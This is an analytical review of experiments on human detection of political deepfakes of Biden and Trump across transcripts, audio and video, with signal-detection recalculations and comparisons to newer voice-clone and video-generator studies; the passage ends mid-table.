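# How well people detect faked political speeches in text, audio and video

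## What the experiments asked and how they were built

A deepfake is audio or video made or altered with machine learning so that someone appears to say or do something they did not. Much of the public worry about deepfakes concerns politics. A convincing clip of a candidate saying something ruinous, released days before a vote, might sway voters before anyone could correct it. Impostors have already tried something similar with sound alone. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* recounts that 20,000 residents received a robocall before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024 that impersonated President Joe Biden and encouraged them to skip the vote.

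How much harm such fakes can do depends partly on how well ordinary people detect them. Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, measured this in five preregistered experiments, filing their planned analyses before they collected the data. They gave 2,215 people short speeches by Biden and Donald Trump, some real and some fabricated, and in most of the experiments asked which were which. A speech could appear as a transcript, audio, silent video or video with audio. Comparing these forms, or modalities, bears on the older question of whether a false speech is more convincing when people watch it than when they read it. Accuracy in these experiments rose as sound and pictures were added, though many people would guess that video makes a false speech more convincing.

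### Is video more convincing than text?

The usual guess is based on the realism heuristic, a mental rule of thumb that whatever seems real is credible. The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar described it in 2008. Video resembles the world more closely than print does, so people should trust it more. Pictures, movement and sound also take up attention that a reader could have spent on weighing the claim. A deepfake video should therefore fool more people than the same words on a page, provided it has no obvious flaws. That condition matters because a mistake in the voice, lips or timing gives viewers a clue that no transcript contains.

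Sundar, Molina and Cho (2021), in *Seeing Is Believing*, tested the idea in India, where false rumours on WhatsApp had led to lynchings. Field workers showed 180 people one of three false stories as text, audio or video. The stories were about rice made of plastic, a supposed terrorist posing as a clothes salesman, and a politician who seemed to be drunk. On a seven-point credibility scale, video averaged 4.58, audio 3.94 and text 3.87. People with little interest in the subject rated video highest, while those who cared about it rated text and audio higher than video. These results support the heuristic, but the sample was small, there were only three stories, and the video of the politician was ordinary footage with the sound slowed down, not a deepfake.

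Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, found that deepfake video was no more convincing than fake audio or text. They hired a professional impersonator of Senator Elizabeth Warren and invented several scandals in which she says something damaging. According to Nieman Lab's description of an early version of the study, they wrote the lines to sound plausible and presented the scandals as deepfake video, audio, a text headline or an openly comic sketch. In autumn 2020, a nationally representative sample of 5,724 people scrolled through a mock news feed. According to WashU, the video deceived 42% of those who saw it, the audio 44% and the text 42%.

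Barari and colleagues compared formats using only the Warren scandals, all of them false, so the comparison measured belief in fakes and could not show whether people told them from real material. In a second task, people sorted real clips from fabricated ones, but every item was a video. Groh and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the result when they cite this study as finding no difference between modalities in how well people discern truth.

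A third study, *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021), measured separately whether people believed the depicted event had happened and whether the message changed their attitudes. It used 48 political advertisements and 24 popular YouTube videos about COVID-19. For each message, the 7,609 American respondents watched the video, read a detailed transcript or saw nothing. Compared with text, video raised belief that the event had happened by 0.26 to 0.28 standard deviations, but moved attitudes by only 0.08 to 0.11. So video may well make people more likely to believe that a senator made a promise without making the promise much more persuasive. Because the clips were existing advertisements and broadcasts, not deepfakes, the study doesn't show whether video adds as much credibility to an event that never took place.

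Other work is just as mixed. Groh and colleagues describe one experiment in which deepfakes produced no more false memories than the same false news in text, and another in which a deepfake of a Dutch politician was no more persuasive than its words alone. In later research, *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) found in an experiment with 2,085 people that fake scandal videos damaged politicians' reputations while text-only fakes did not, but PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* reports that deepfakes of fabricated stories about Irish politicians may have had no advantage over plain text.

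Most of these studies used only a handful of clips, which can differ in many ways besides their modality. A study that shows people only false items also can't separate their ability to detect fakes from their general tendency to believe what they are shown. People who believe 60% of fake videos aren't distinguishing them from real ones if they also believe 60% of real videos, but they can tell them apart to some extent if they believe 95%. A better test needs a fair number of both real and false speeches, with each speech presented in every modality.

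### The speeches

That test uses the Presidential Deepfakes Dataset (PDD), which Sankaranarayanan, Groh and colleagues released in 2021 with a paper of the same name. It has 32 clips, which last 15 to 30 seconds and average 21. Biden speaks in half of them and Trump in the other half. In each clip, the speaker gives a political opinion on a subject like gun control, school reform or social security, in a formal setting such as a press briefing or a debate. He is alone in the frame, and the camera barely moves.

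The original set has sixteen real clips and sixteen voice-actor deepfakes. For each fake, the researchers wrote a false script, had an impressionist read it, and altered the lips in genuine footage to match. In 2023 the team remade the sixteen fakes to a higher standard in two versions, one with a voice actor and one with a text-to-speech (TTS) voice generated by software trained on the politician's own speech. The published paper omits how they did this, at the request of the journal's editors, to limit misuse.

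The dataset is balanced by speaker, by authenticity, and by whether a speech fits or goes against what the public takes to be the speaker's views. For example, four of Trump's eight fakes have conservative lines and four have liberal ones, including a plea for more money for public schools. Real and fake speeches are equally likely to sound out of character, so thinking "Trump would never say that" does not help readers tell them apart on average. This is a sensible control, but it also makes the transcripts harder to judge than many real hoaxes would be.

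To check the balance, Groh and colleagues had 84 people rate how well each transcript matched the politician's views. Ratings for speeches meant to fit and speeches meant to clash differed by a little under half a standard deviation. (The printed averages, −0.25 for fitting speeches and 0.21 for clashing ones, have the opposite signs to those the rating scale implies, which looks like a coding or reporting error.) The researchers also kept very inflammatory content out of the false scripts to make the clips less likely to spread, which removed another easy clue. In Barari and colleagues' sorting task, 89% of people correctly identified a deepfake of Trump announcing his resignation, while 21% identified a dull one of Hillary Clinton on tax policy.

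### The experiments

The design changed a good deal between 2021 and 2023. Experiment 1b, an open, unregistered copy of Experiment 1a, is not counted among the five experiments or the 2,215 people.

| Experiment | Participants | Dates | Stimuli | Modalities | Share of fakes | Feedback | Told the share? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 501 | 20 March–8 April 2021 | 32 original PDD clips | Seven forms of text, audio and video | 50% | After each answer | Yes |
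| 1b | 41,313 website visitors | 19 March 2021–30 June 2022 | Same as 1a | Same as 1a | 50% | After each answer | Yes |
| 2 | 302 | 9 June 2023 | 20 of 60: 48 PDD clips with remade fakes, 12 others | Video with audio | 60% | At the end | No |
| 3 | 1,006 | 15–20 June 2023 | 20 of 32 PDD clips, fakes with TTS voices | Transcript, audio, silent video, video with audio | 20% or 80% | At the end | No |
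| 4 | 206 | 14 June 2023 | 16 real PDD clips, original or actor's voice | Audio, video with audio | 50% (actor's voice) | At the end | No |
| 5 | 200 | 22 December 2023 | 10 of 32 PDD clips, fakes with TTS voices | Transcript, audio, silent video, video with audio | 50% | At the end | No |

In Experiments 1a and 1b, each speech existed in seven forms: a transcript, plus audio, silent video and video with audio, each with and without subtitles. Participants got a randomly assigned form and never got the same speech twice. The words were the same in every form, so any difference between modalities comes from the presentation. The website displayed the question "Did Joseph Biden say that?" (or Donald Trump) and a reminder that half of the items were fabricated. Participants moved a slider to show how confident they were, then saw the correct answer, so they could learn as they went.

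Experiments 2 and 3 dropped the reminder and the running feedback, which brings them somewhat closer to ordinary life. People chose "Real" or "Fake" and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The twelve extra clips in Experiment 2 come from the study by Barari and colleagues and include face swaps onto television comedy sketches, so they test whether the results depend on sober presidential speeches. Experiment 3 varied the base rate, which is the share of items that are fabricated. Some participants saw 4 fakes among 20 speeches and others saw 16. The silent clips in Experiment 3 seem to have had subtitles, judging by how the paper reports them, so viewers could still read the words.

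Experiment 4 isolated the voice by using only genuine visuals, so the question was whether the speaker or an actor supplied the sound. In Experiment 5, participants answered "What comes to mind" after each item, with no mention of authenticity. They had to write at least 50 characters and spend at least 30 seconds, which is more thought than people give most posts on a phone. Three of the researchers then read all 2,200 answers and decided by majority which ones voiced a suspicion of fakery. Agreement between pairs of readers, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 means chance agreement and 1 perfect agreement), was high for video with audio (0.69 to 0.90) and much lower for transcripts (0.35 to 0.72), evidently because answers such as "I'm not sure Trump said this" are hard to classify. Each participant also saw one blatant deepfake, either first or last, to test whether having just seen a fake makes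 people more suspicious.

The recruited participants were Americans from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In Experiment 1a, they were split almost evenly between Democrats and Republicans; in Experiments 2 to 4, between 62% and 65% leaned Democratic. In 2021, 73% had seen at least a few deepfakes, and by June 2023 the figure was 85% or more. The visitors in Experiment 1b found the experiment's website through search engines or the news. Three-quarters were from outside the United States, and only 15% finished all 32 speeches. There were enough visitors to make the averages precise, but they were not a representative sample of any particular population.

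### Measuring detection

Accuracy is the share of judgments, real or fake, that are correct. Someone who tosses a coin scores 50% whatever the mix of items. Accuracy depends both on how well a person can tell fakes from real speeches and on how readily that person says "fake". Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separates the two using the hit rate H, which is the share of fakes that a person calls fake, and the false alarm rate F, which is the share of real items that the person calls fake.

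Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

and response bias is

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

The function z converts a share into the point on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, that has that share of the area under the curve to its left. Half of the area lies to the left of the middle, so z(0.50) is 0, while z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means that a person calls real and fabricated items fake equally often and so cannot tell them apart. A negative c means that the person leans towards answering "fake", and a positive c means that they lean towards "real".

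In a hypothetical test, a suspicious viewer calls 84% of fakes fake but also 50% of real clips, so d′ = 0.99 − 0 = 0.99 and c = −0.50. A more even-handed viewer calls 69% of fakes and 31% of real clips fake, so d′ = 0.50 − (−0.50), or about 0.99 before rounding, and c = 0. The two are equally good at telling fakes from real clips, but their accuracy differs. When 80% of the clips are fake, the suspicious viewer is 77% accurate and the even-handed one 69%. When only 20% are fake, the suspicious viewer drops to 57% and the other stays at 69%. Accuracy figures from tests with different proportions of fakes are therefore hard to compare directly.

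The two measures also make the realism heuristic easier to test, because they separate two effects that video can have at once. If video only makes people more trusting, they will say "fake" less often about both real and fabricated clips, so H and F fall, c rises, and d′ need not change. If sound and pictures give people usable clues, H rises relative to F and d′ grows.

Groh and colleagues report accuracy and regressions but not d′, so every d′ and c in the following sections is calculated from their pooled percentages. Pooling combines people with different tendencies to judge speeches real or fake, which tends to pull d′ towards zero. These estimates have no margins of error and are precise enough to show only large differences between conditions.

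## What transcripts, sound and pictures each add to accuracy

In Experiment 1a, the 501 participants judged 57% of transcripts correctly, only slightly better than chance. Accuracy rose when they could see or hear the speaker, and reached 86% for video with audio.

People judged silent video without subtitles correctly 64% of the time, more often than they did transcripts, even though the only words they could get from the video were those they could lip-read. Adding subtitles raised accuracy to 69%. Sound helped much more than subtitles did. People who only listened were right 81% of the time, and adding video to the sound raised accuracy by about five points. Subtitles made no difference to clips that already had sound, presumably because people could already hear the words.

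| Modality | Experiment 1a | Experiment 1b | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% | 43% | 58% |
| Silent video | 64% | 65% (with and without subtitles) | – |
| Silent video with subtitles | 69% | (included above) | 62% |
| Audio | 81% | 74% | 65% |
| Video with audio | 86% | 83% | 74% |
| Video with audio and subtitles | 85% | 82% | – |

The January 2024 revision of the study's preprint, *Human Detection of Political Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022), gives separate results for real and fabricated speeches. It weights accuracy by confidence, so someone who is 90% confident scores 90 if right and 10 if wrong. The average score on fakes rose from 51 with transcripts to 85 with video and audio, while the score on real speeches rose from 63 to 81. Sound and pictures therefore helped people recognise both, especially fakes.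 Scores on fakes would have fallen if video had simply made people more trusting.

With video and audio, participants called 87% of fakes and 15% of real speeches fake, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.2 and a bias (c) close to zero. An accuracy of 57% on transcripts corresponds to a d′ of only about 0.35 if readers are equally inclined to answer "fake" or "real".

The confidence score also explains why the video figures in the published article's discussion are lower than those in its results. Groh and colleagues give 66% for silent video with subtitles and 82% for video with audio in the discussion, but 69% and 85 to 86% in the results. The lower figures match the confidence scores (57.7 + 8.7 and 57.7 + 24.8), so they seem to have used confidence scores for video alongside plain accuracy for transcripts and audio. The table above uses plain accuracy throughout.

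### Why website visitors did worse than chance on transcripts

The 41,313 visitors in Experiment 1b did nearly as well as the recruited participants on video with audio, but they judged only 43% of transcripts correctly. Over some 60,000 transcript judgments, that is too far below 50% to be chance. A bias towards one answer can't explain it either, since always answering "real" would score 50%. So visitors called real transcripts fake more often than they did fabricated ones, with a d′ of about −0.35.

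Groh and colleagues don't explain why visitors scored below 50%. One likely factor is that most visitors were outside the United States and probably knew less about what Biden and Trump had really said. The gap between the two groups fits that idea, since it was 14 points for transcripts, 7 for audio, where knowing the voice helps, and about 3 for video with audio. But lack of knowledge alone should only lower accuracy to 50%, and so should judging by stereotype, because of how the dataset is balanced. To score below 50%, visitors must have found the invented speeches more typical of the two men than the genuine ones.

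Visitors' lack of practice explains little of the difference in accuracy between them and recruited participants. Visitors judged about ten items each on average, while recruited participants judged 32, but accuracy in Experiment 1a rose by only 0.12 percentage points per item, or less than four points over the whole test.

The 43% may also be a mistake. It is exactly 100 minus 57, so someone may have reversed the coding of transcripts, or reported the share of wrong answers, in one of the two experiments. The deposited response data could settle this, but until someone checks them, the 43% is weak evidence that text misleads people.

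### The repeat with synthetic voices

Experiment 3 tested 1,006 new people on the same speeches, with remade fakes and synthetic voices. Accuracy was 58% for transcripts, 62% for silent video, 65% for audio and 74% for video with audio. The formats ranked in the same order as before, but the gap between the highest and lowest narrowed from 29 points to 16. Accuracy fell most on audio, and it seems this was mainly because the new voices were more convincing. Accuracy on transcripts was almost the same as in 2021, so removing the running feedback and the reminder about the share of fakes evidently made little difference, at least for readers.

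Pictures became more useful as the fake voices improved between Experiment 1a and Experiment 3. Adding pictures to audio raised accuracy by five points in Experiment 1a and nine in Experiment 3. Adding sound to subtitled silent video raised it by 17 points in Experiment 1a and 12 in Experiment 3. How much each channel contributes therefore depends partly on which part of the fakes is worst made.

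Fakes again accounted for most of the gain. According to the regressions in the preprint by Groh and colleagues, video with audio raised accuracy over transcripts by 21 points on fakes and 12 on real speeches. For audio alone the gains were 11 and 3, and for subtitled silent video 8 and 0. (The published article gives larger gains on fakes, of 27, 15 and 11 points, but those apply only to participants who saw few fakes.)

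Converting the regression estimates to signal detection measures and averaging over the two groups gives a d′ (the ability to tell real from fake) of about 0.5 for transcripts, 0.8 for silent video, 0.9 for audio and 1.5 for video with audio. The bias c falls from about 0.15 for transcripts, a slight lean towards "real", to zero for video with audio. The realism heuristic instead predicts that people lean more towards "real" when they can see and hear the speaker than when they read a transcript.

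Accuracy varied a good deal between speeches, which the averages don't show. The team therefore compared modalities one speech at a time, with a correction to limit the share of false positives across the many tests. People judged 21 of the 32 speeches (14 of the 16 fakes and 7 of the 16 real ones) significantly less accurately as transcripts than as video with audio. They judged only 9 significantly less accurately as transcripts than as audio, and only 6 significantly less accurately than as silent video. They judged two speeches more accurately as transcripts. Accuracy on one real Biden speech was 74% as a transcript and 60% as audio, and accuracy on one fake Biden speech was 80% as a transcript and 66% as silent video.

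Each speech got only about 150 judgments in each format, so these tests would miss most differences of less than ten points. Even so, the advantage over text is clear for most speeches only when people get both sound and pictures.

### How it is said or what is said

Groh and colleagues conclude that people rely more on how something is said than on what is said. In their data, voice and pictures improve accuracy more than the words do. That doesn't establish that people rely more on voice and pictures, because people can rely heavily on a clue that is often wrong.

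The results for individual transcripts suggest that readers judged them by their content. In Experiment 3, the share of correct answers ranged from 32% to 80% across the sixteen fabricated transcripts and from 32% to 85% across the sixteen real ones. If readers had guessed, nearly all of these figures would be within eight or nine points of 50%. Readers evidently reacted strongly to the words and often agreed with one another, but the majority was wrong on eight of the sixteen fakes.

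The words still seem to have mattered when people could see and hear the speaker. Across the 32 speeches, accuracy on the transcript and accuracy on the video with audio correlate at about 0.7, calculated from the figures in the preprint. The fake Trump speech that only 32% of readers caught was also the hardest item as video with audio, at 49%. The fake that readers caught most often, at 80%, was caught by 90% of people who saw it as video with audio. The correlation doesn't prove that viewers were weighing the content, since some may have remembered the real speeches, for example, but it is evidence against the idea that the words hardly count once people can hear a voice.

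The transcripts were poor evidence partly because the researchers designed them to be hard to judge. According to the preprint, the team took statements from pundits and fact-checking sites that resembled each politician's style but misrepresented his positions. They used common false-news tricks, such as presenting a view the politician once held as his current one, or attributing an ally's or opponent's words to him. They also kept to a few topics so that the subject would not reveal which statements were fake. Balancing statements that fit the politician with ones that clashed made the transcripts even harder to judge.

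The balance prevents people from scoring well on transcripts just by knowing which party each man belongs to. Because the wording was the same in every modality, it can't explain the gains from sound and pictures. But the scripts do affect how badly people do on transcripts, and therefore the comparison between how a speech is delivered and what it says. If the fakes had absurd scripts and flawless voices, the words could easily be more useful than the sound for spotting them. Newspaper readers can also check who reported a quotation and when, which participants could not do with only a transcript.

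Completely separating how a politician speaks from what they say would also require a condition that the experiments lack, such as a voice muffled until nobody can make out the words. Because the audio always includes the words, the closest estimate of the voice's contribution is the difference in accuracy between transcripts and audio, which was 24 points in 2021 and 7 in 2023.

In the Warren experiment by Barari and colleagues, video deceived about as many people as audio or text. This seems to conflict with the evidence that sound and pictures help expose fakes, but the findings are compatible if sound and pictures mainly help people who are already checking. Participants scrolling through the experiment's news feed weren't asked to sort real from fake. Its text version was also a headline reporting a scandal rather than a transcript of the speaker's words. The experiment covered only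 one speaker and a few scandals, a small sample given how widely the 32 presidential speeches vary.

### Reflective reasoning and party loyalty

Experiment 1a also included three questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether people stop to question a tempting wrong answer. In one well-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

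In the abstract of the September 2022 version of their preprint, Groh and colleagues claimed that people with low scores relied too much on what was said and made less use of visual information. They dropped that claim from the published article and reported only that accuracy rose by 2.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.0) for each question a participant got right. People who answered all three correctly would therefore do about six points better than people who answered none, which is small compared with the 29-point difference between transcripts and video with audio. Even that small difference may only reflect how careful participants were, since people who take care over the questions probably also take care over the videos.

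Other research also links reflection to detection. *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (2023) cites earlier work in which people who scored higher on reflection tests detected more artificial media and were less likely to share deepfakes by accident. In *Is this real?*, Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that students' scores on a longer, seven-question test predicted how well they detected deepfake videos, but not fake photographs of faces. The relation was weak. Even with mood, technical skill and several other measures added, the statistical model accounted for only about 10% of the differences in how well people detected the videos. None of this work tests the claim about over-reliance on content, which would require evidence that low scorers are more easily swayed by whether a statement fits the speaker.

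The effect of party loyalty is also unknown. Groh and colleagues had preregistered a test of whether motivated reasoning, the habit of believing what suits one's side, is stronger for video than for other media. They planned to compare answers by the participant's party, the speaker and the content, but left the analysis out, explaining that it would not directly test motivated reasoning. That is fair, since Democrats and Republicans may also differ in what they know about each man. But even a descriptive result would have been useful, because people usually come to political clips with party loyalties.

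### What viewers notice, and how they compare with algorithms

In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, Chen and Goh (2026) asked 195 people in Singapore aged 21 to 40 which cues they used to judge whether videos of public figures were real. Each person judged two real and two fake videos and ticked the visual, audio and knowledge-based cues they had used. They correctly identified 79% of the real videos and 72% of the fakes, which gives a d′ of about 1.4, close to the 1.5 for video with audio in Experiment 3. They were equally confident in their judgments of real and fake videos. In more than three-quarters of cases, they reported using all three types of cue.

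Chen and Goh report that people were more accurate on real videos, but not on fakes, when they cited more types of cue. They were right about 62% of the real videos when they cited one type, 75% when they cited two and 82% when they cited three. On fakes, accuracy was 82%, 81% and 71%, though those differences could be due to chance. The pattern looks more like a change in bias than in skill. Skill (d′) is about 1.2, 1.6 and 1.5 for one, two and three types, while bias (c) moves steadily from −0.3 to 0.2, towards answering "real".

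A likely reason is that people chose their cues to match an answer they had already reached. Someone who noticed a strange mouth would tick the visual box and say "fake", while someone who found nothing wrong would tick every box. People cited only visual cues in 14 cases and said "fake" in 13 of them, although 8 of the videos were real.

The study's accuracy figures for single cues can't be used as accuracy rates because they appear to show how often people ticked each cue. For instance, the reported accuracy of facial appearance on fakes is 84%, and people ticked that cue in 327 of the 390 fake-video judgments, which is also 84%. All eighteen figures match the cue's frequency in this way. People ticked the speaker's voice for 81% of real videos and 69% of fakes, and facial appearance for 78% of real videos and 84% of fakes. This fits a pattern in which a natural voice reassures people and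 an odd face makes them suspicious.

In their 2026 study, Pehlivanoglu and colleagues also compared people with detection software. The software did better on photographs, and people did better on videos. In the first part, 2,203 students rated photographs of faces, half of them generated by a neural network. They were right 49% of the time, no better than chance, while the better of two algorithms scored 97%. In the second part, 1,901 students watched ten-second videos of strangers, half of them deepfakes. The students scored 63% and the better algorithm 49%. The algorithm labelled nearly every video fake, including 86% of the real ones.

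The photograph and video tests differed in more than movement, so comparing them doesn't establish that movement helps people and confuses machines. The photographs showed wholly invented faces, while the videos were altered footage of real people. The researchers also deliberately chose video detectors that had not been trained on this collection of clips, and one of them dated from 2018. Their result is therefore better evidence of how badly those detectors handled unfamiliar material than of what the best software could do. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues had noted a similar problem in 2021, when a leading detector did poorly on deepfakes of world leaders that ordinary people spotted quite accurately.

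The students' score on video gives a d′ of about 0.7, well below the 1.5 and 2.2 for video with audio in the presidential experiments. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues had excluded clips with altered sound, and about half of the students watched with the sound off, so the voice could not reveal a fake. The students also did not know the speakers, whereas viewers of the Biden and Trump clips could compare the speakers with their memory of them and could look for errors in the voice as well as the lips.

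## What better synthetic voices and video do to detection

Hearing the speaker helped people much more in 2021, when impressionists supplied the fake voices, than in 2023, when software did. Two experiments by Groh and colleagues help to explain the difference. Experiment 2 compared an actor's voice with a synthetic (TTS) voice in the same fabricated speeches, and Experiment 4 put an actor's voice over genuine footage.

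### Synthetic voices compared with an impressionist

The 302 people in Experiment 2 recognised 86% of the real presidential clips. They caught 83% of the fakes with an actor's voice but only 72% of those with a text-to-speech voice. The 95% confidence interval for this 11-point gap is about 5 to 18 points, calculated from the standard error in the preprint by Groh and colleagues.

Viewers saw the real clips and both kinds of fake in one mixed series, so the same false alarm rate, 14%, applies to both:

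- Actor's voice: d′ = z(0.83) − z(0.14) = 0.95 + 1.08 ≈ 2.0
- TTS voice: d′ = z(0.72) − z(0.14) = 0.58 + 1.08 ≈ 1.7

The synthetic voice made the fakes harder to spot, but viewers still caught most of them. Better visuals seem to have mattered less. The 2021 fakes, which had rougher visuals and different impressionists, gave a d′ of about 2.2, and their viewers had the advantage of being told the answer after every clip.

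People caught the TTS version less often than the actor's version in 13 of the 16 speeches, but the difference was statistically significant in only five, all of them Trump speeches. Detection may also differ in the other speeches, because each version got only about 75 judgments and a gap had to reach roughly 15 points to be significant. People caught the TTS voices about equally often, averaging 73% across the eight Trump fakes and 72% across the eight Biden fakes. They caught the actor's voice 87% of the time as Trump and 79% as Biden. Part of the overall gap therefore probably reflects a weak Trump impression, and a better impressionist might have narrowed it.

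The twelve clips borrowed from Barari and colleagues gave similar results to the presidential ones, with 83% of the fakes and 85% of the real videos judged correctly. Accuracy varied widely from video to video. Viewers caught two of the borrowed Trump fakes 97% of the time, including one in which he announces the eradication of AIDS. They caught a text-to-speech fake of him professing his respect for women only 56% of the time. The real video they most often mistook for a fake was a recording of Barack Obama talking to Dmitry Medvedev near a microphone he didn't know was on. Across the 60 videos, average confidence and average accuracy correlated at 0.66, so people had some sense of which clips were hard.

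### Why people did worse on audio in 2023

People judged 81% of audio clips correctly in Experiment 1a and 65% in Experiment 3. The fake voices changed from impressionists to software in between, but so did much else:

- The researchers added background noise and echo to the remade fakes.
- The running feedback and the reminder about the share of fakes had gone, and that share was no longer 50%.
- The question became "Fabricated or Authentic?", with two buttons instead of a slider.
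- Some of the audio clips in 2021 had subtitles.
- The most accurate 1% of participants in 2021 earned a $5 bonus.
- Two years had passed, and more people had seen deepfakes.

The new source footage and the touched-up faces can't explain the fall, since people who only listened never saw them.

The 206 participants in Experiment 4 had no running feedback or reminder about the share of fakes either, but by sound alone they still judged correctly 80% of the time whether a voice was the politician's or an actor's. Their d′ was about 1.7, close to the 1.8 or so that an accuracy of 81% implies for Experiment 1a, and far above the 0.9 for audio in Experiment 3. Removing the feedback evidently did little to stop people recognising an impressionist, so most of the fall between Experiments 1a and 3 probably comes from the synthetic voices. The comparison is imperfect because the instructions in Experiment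 4 told listeners that any false voice would be an actor's. Accuracy also rose by 0.3 points with each item, perhaps because listeners got used to hearing the same man.

Groh and colleagues describe the synthetic audio as nearly indistinguishable from real audio. That can be consistent with an accuracy of 65%, because people scored only seven points lower from the words alone.

### What a flawless picture adds

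Experiment 4 also tested fakes with no visual flaws, in which the team matched the actor's recording to the speaker's lips in the genuine footage. In the table, a "hit" means recognizing the actor's voice as an actor's, and a "false alarm" means mistaking the politician's own voice for an actor's. The figures come from the regression in the preprint.

| Form | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
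|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound alone | 84.8% | 24.4% | 1.72 | −0.17 |
| Sound with genuine footage | 74.9% | 15.6% | 1.68 | +0.17 |

For sound alone, z(0.848) is 1.03 and z(0.244) is −0.69. Subtracting the second from the first gives d′ = 1.72, and c = −½(1.03 − 0.69) = −0.17, which is a bias towards answering "actor". With footage, z(0.749) is 0.67 and z(0.156) is −1.01, so d′ = 1.68 and c = −½(0.67 − 1.01) = +0.17, which is a bias towards answering "real".

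The footage made people more willing to accept any voice as authentic, as the realism heuristic predicts, but barely changed their ability to tell the voices apart. They recognised the politician's own voice more often and caught the actor less often, so their overall accuracy stayed at 80%. The shift towards acceptance was large for some speeches. In one Biden speech, people caught the actor 81% of the time by sound alone and 51% with the footage, though each figure rests on fewer than 50 judgments.

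In Experiment 3, by contrast, adding video to the audio raised d′ from about 0.9 to 1.5. The altered faces and lips probably had visible flaws or did not quite match the sound, which helped people spot the fakes.

Nobody in these experiments saw a flawless picture with a TTS voice, but the results allow a rough projection. Listeners in Experiment 3 caught about 66% of the fakes and called 32% of the real clips fake. If genuine-looking footage shifted their bias as much as it did in Experiment 4 and didn't change d′, they would catch about 53% of fakes and call 21% of real clips fake. Their accuracy would barely change, but more of their mistakes would be fakes judged to be real.

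### Newer voices

Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, tested a much wider range of voices. In an online game, 1,768 people made 35,532 judgments of real recordings and of fakes from 138 systems. Some systems turn text into speech, and others make a recording of one person sound like someone else. Each clip had an even chance of being real, and players learned the answer after every guess. The game repeated one from 2021, in which 472 people judged fakes from 13 older systems.

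Players caught 71.2% of the fakes, nearly as many as in 2021 (72.9%), but recognised only 64.1% of the real recordings, down from 72.7%. Müller and Choong conclude that people have come to distrust real speech but are no worse at hearing flaws in synthetic speech.

Their figures suggest that people did become worse at telling real speech from fake. Sensitivity (d′) fell from about 1.2 to 0.9, while bias (c) moved only from 0 to −0.1, a slight lean towards answering "fake". If players had only grown more suspicious, they would have caught more of the fakes, about 80% at the 2021 sensitivity and the 2026 false alarm rate of 36%. The newer fakes were evidently harder to tell from real speech, and the extra suspicion offset most of the resulting drop in the share that players caught.

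How often players caught a fake depended on the kind of system that made it:

| Type of system | Fakes caught |
|---|---|
| Commercial services | 61.3% |
| Autoregressive language models, which build speech piece by piece, much as chatbots build text | 65.9% |
| Older sequence-to-sequence systems | 75.4% |
| Flow-matching systems, which gradually turn noise into speech | 76.8% |
| Fakes from ASVspoof 5, a research collection | 85.9% |

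The figure for commercial services, combined with a false alarm rate of 36%, gives a d′ of only about 0.65. But flow matching is also a recent method, so newer voices aren't always more convincing.

The evidence that people distrust real speech more than they used to is weaker than the paper's title implies. The real clips in 2026 came from three collections of recordings, and Müller and Choong don't show that these clips were as easy to recognise as the real clips in 2021. A batch of noisy or stilted recordings would lower accuracy without any change in trust. The 2026 players were mostly young volunteers in a game about spotting fakes, and they may differ from the 2021 volunteers.

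The game may also have made players suspicious. It was more likely to show fakes that fooled people, and it told players when they had been wrong. With better fakes, players would more often learn that they had been fooled. The published data include the order of each player's guesses, so other researchers could check whether false alarms rise as people play.

Müller also has a commercial interest in the subject. He works for Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, and for Resemble AI, which sells synthetic voices and whose products the study covers. The finding that commercial voices are the hardest to detect is good publicity for Resemble AI. This doesn't justify dismissing the result, especially as the data are public, but an independent team should repeat the comparison between types of system.

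Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, report that people judged a clone and a real recording to be the same speaker about 80% of the time. They correctly identified a voice as AI-generated about 60% of the time. The two figures measure different things, since someone can think that a clone sounds just like Biden and still suspect that it is AI-generated. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) blur this distinction in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, when they write that listeners "mistook" AI voices for real speakers 80% of the time. For a robocall, though, the resemblance may matter more, because few people who answer the phone are considering whether the voice is AI-generated.

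In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025), listeners tended to label cloned voices as human, even though the researchers had made the clones cheaply from short recordings. This is the opposite of the tendency Müller and Choong found, and another reason to doubt that people have become suspicious of recordings in general.

Practice seems to help only a little. In the game, accuracy was 67% in players' first five rounds and 71% among those who had played more than 15, though part of that difference may be because better players kept going. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, a 2026 study, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI voices but did not make their answers more accurate.

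### Newer video

The presidential fakes altered the face in existing footage. Current video generators can produce the whole scene from a written description (text-to-video) or a single starting picture (image-to-video). For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) made 2,420 such clips with seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. Each clip shows one person speaking, for example in a studio interview or at a podium, and has a real counterpart with a similar setting.

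The paper's subtitle, "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", refers partly to a test in which an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, completed 232 sessions. In each session they judged 30 silent five-second clips, half of them fake, without knowing the proportion. The clips came in equal numbers from DF26 and two other collections, CelebDF++ and DeepSpeak v2, which consist largely of face swaps and animated faces.

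| Collection | Fakes caught | Real clips called fake | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebDF++ | 74.5% | 24.5% | 1.3 |
| DeepSpeak v2 | 69.8% | 27.2% | 1.1 |
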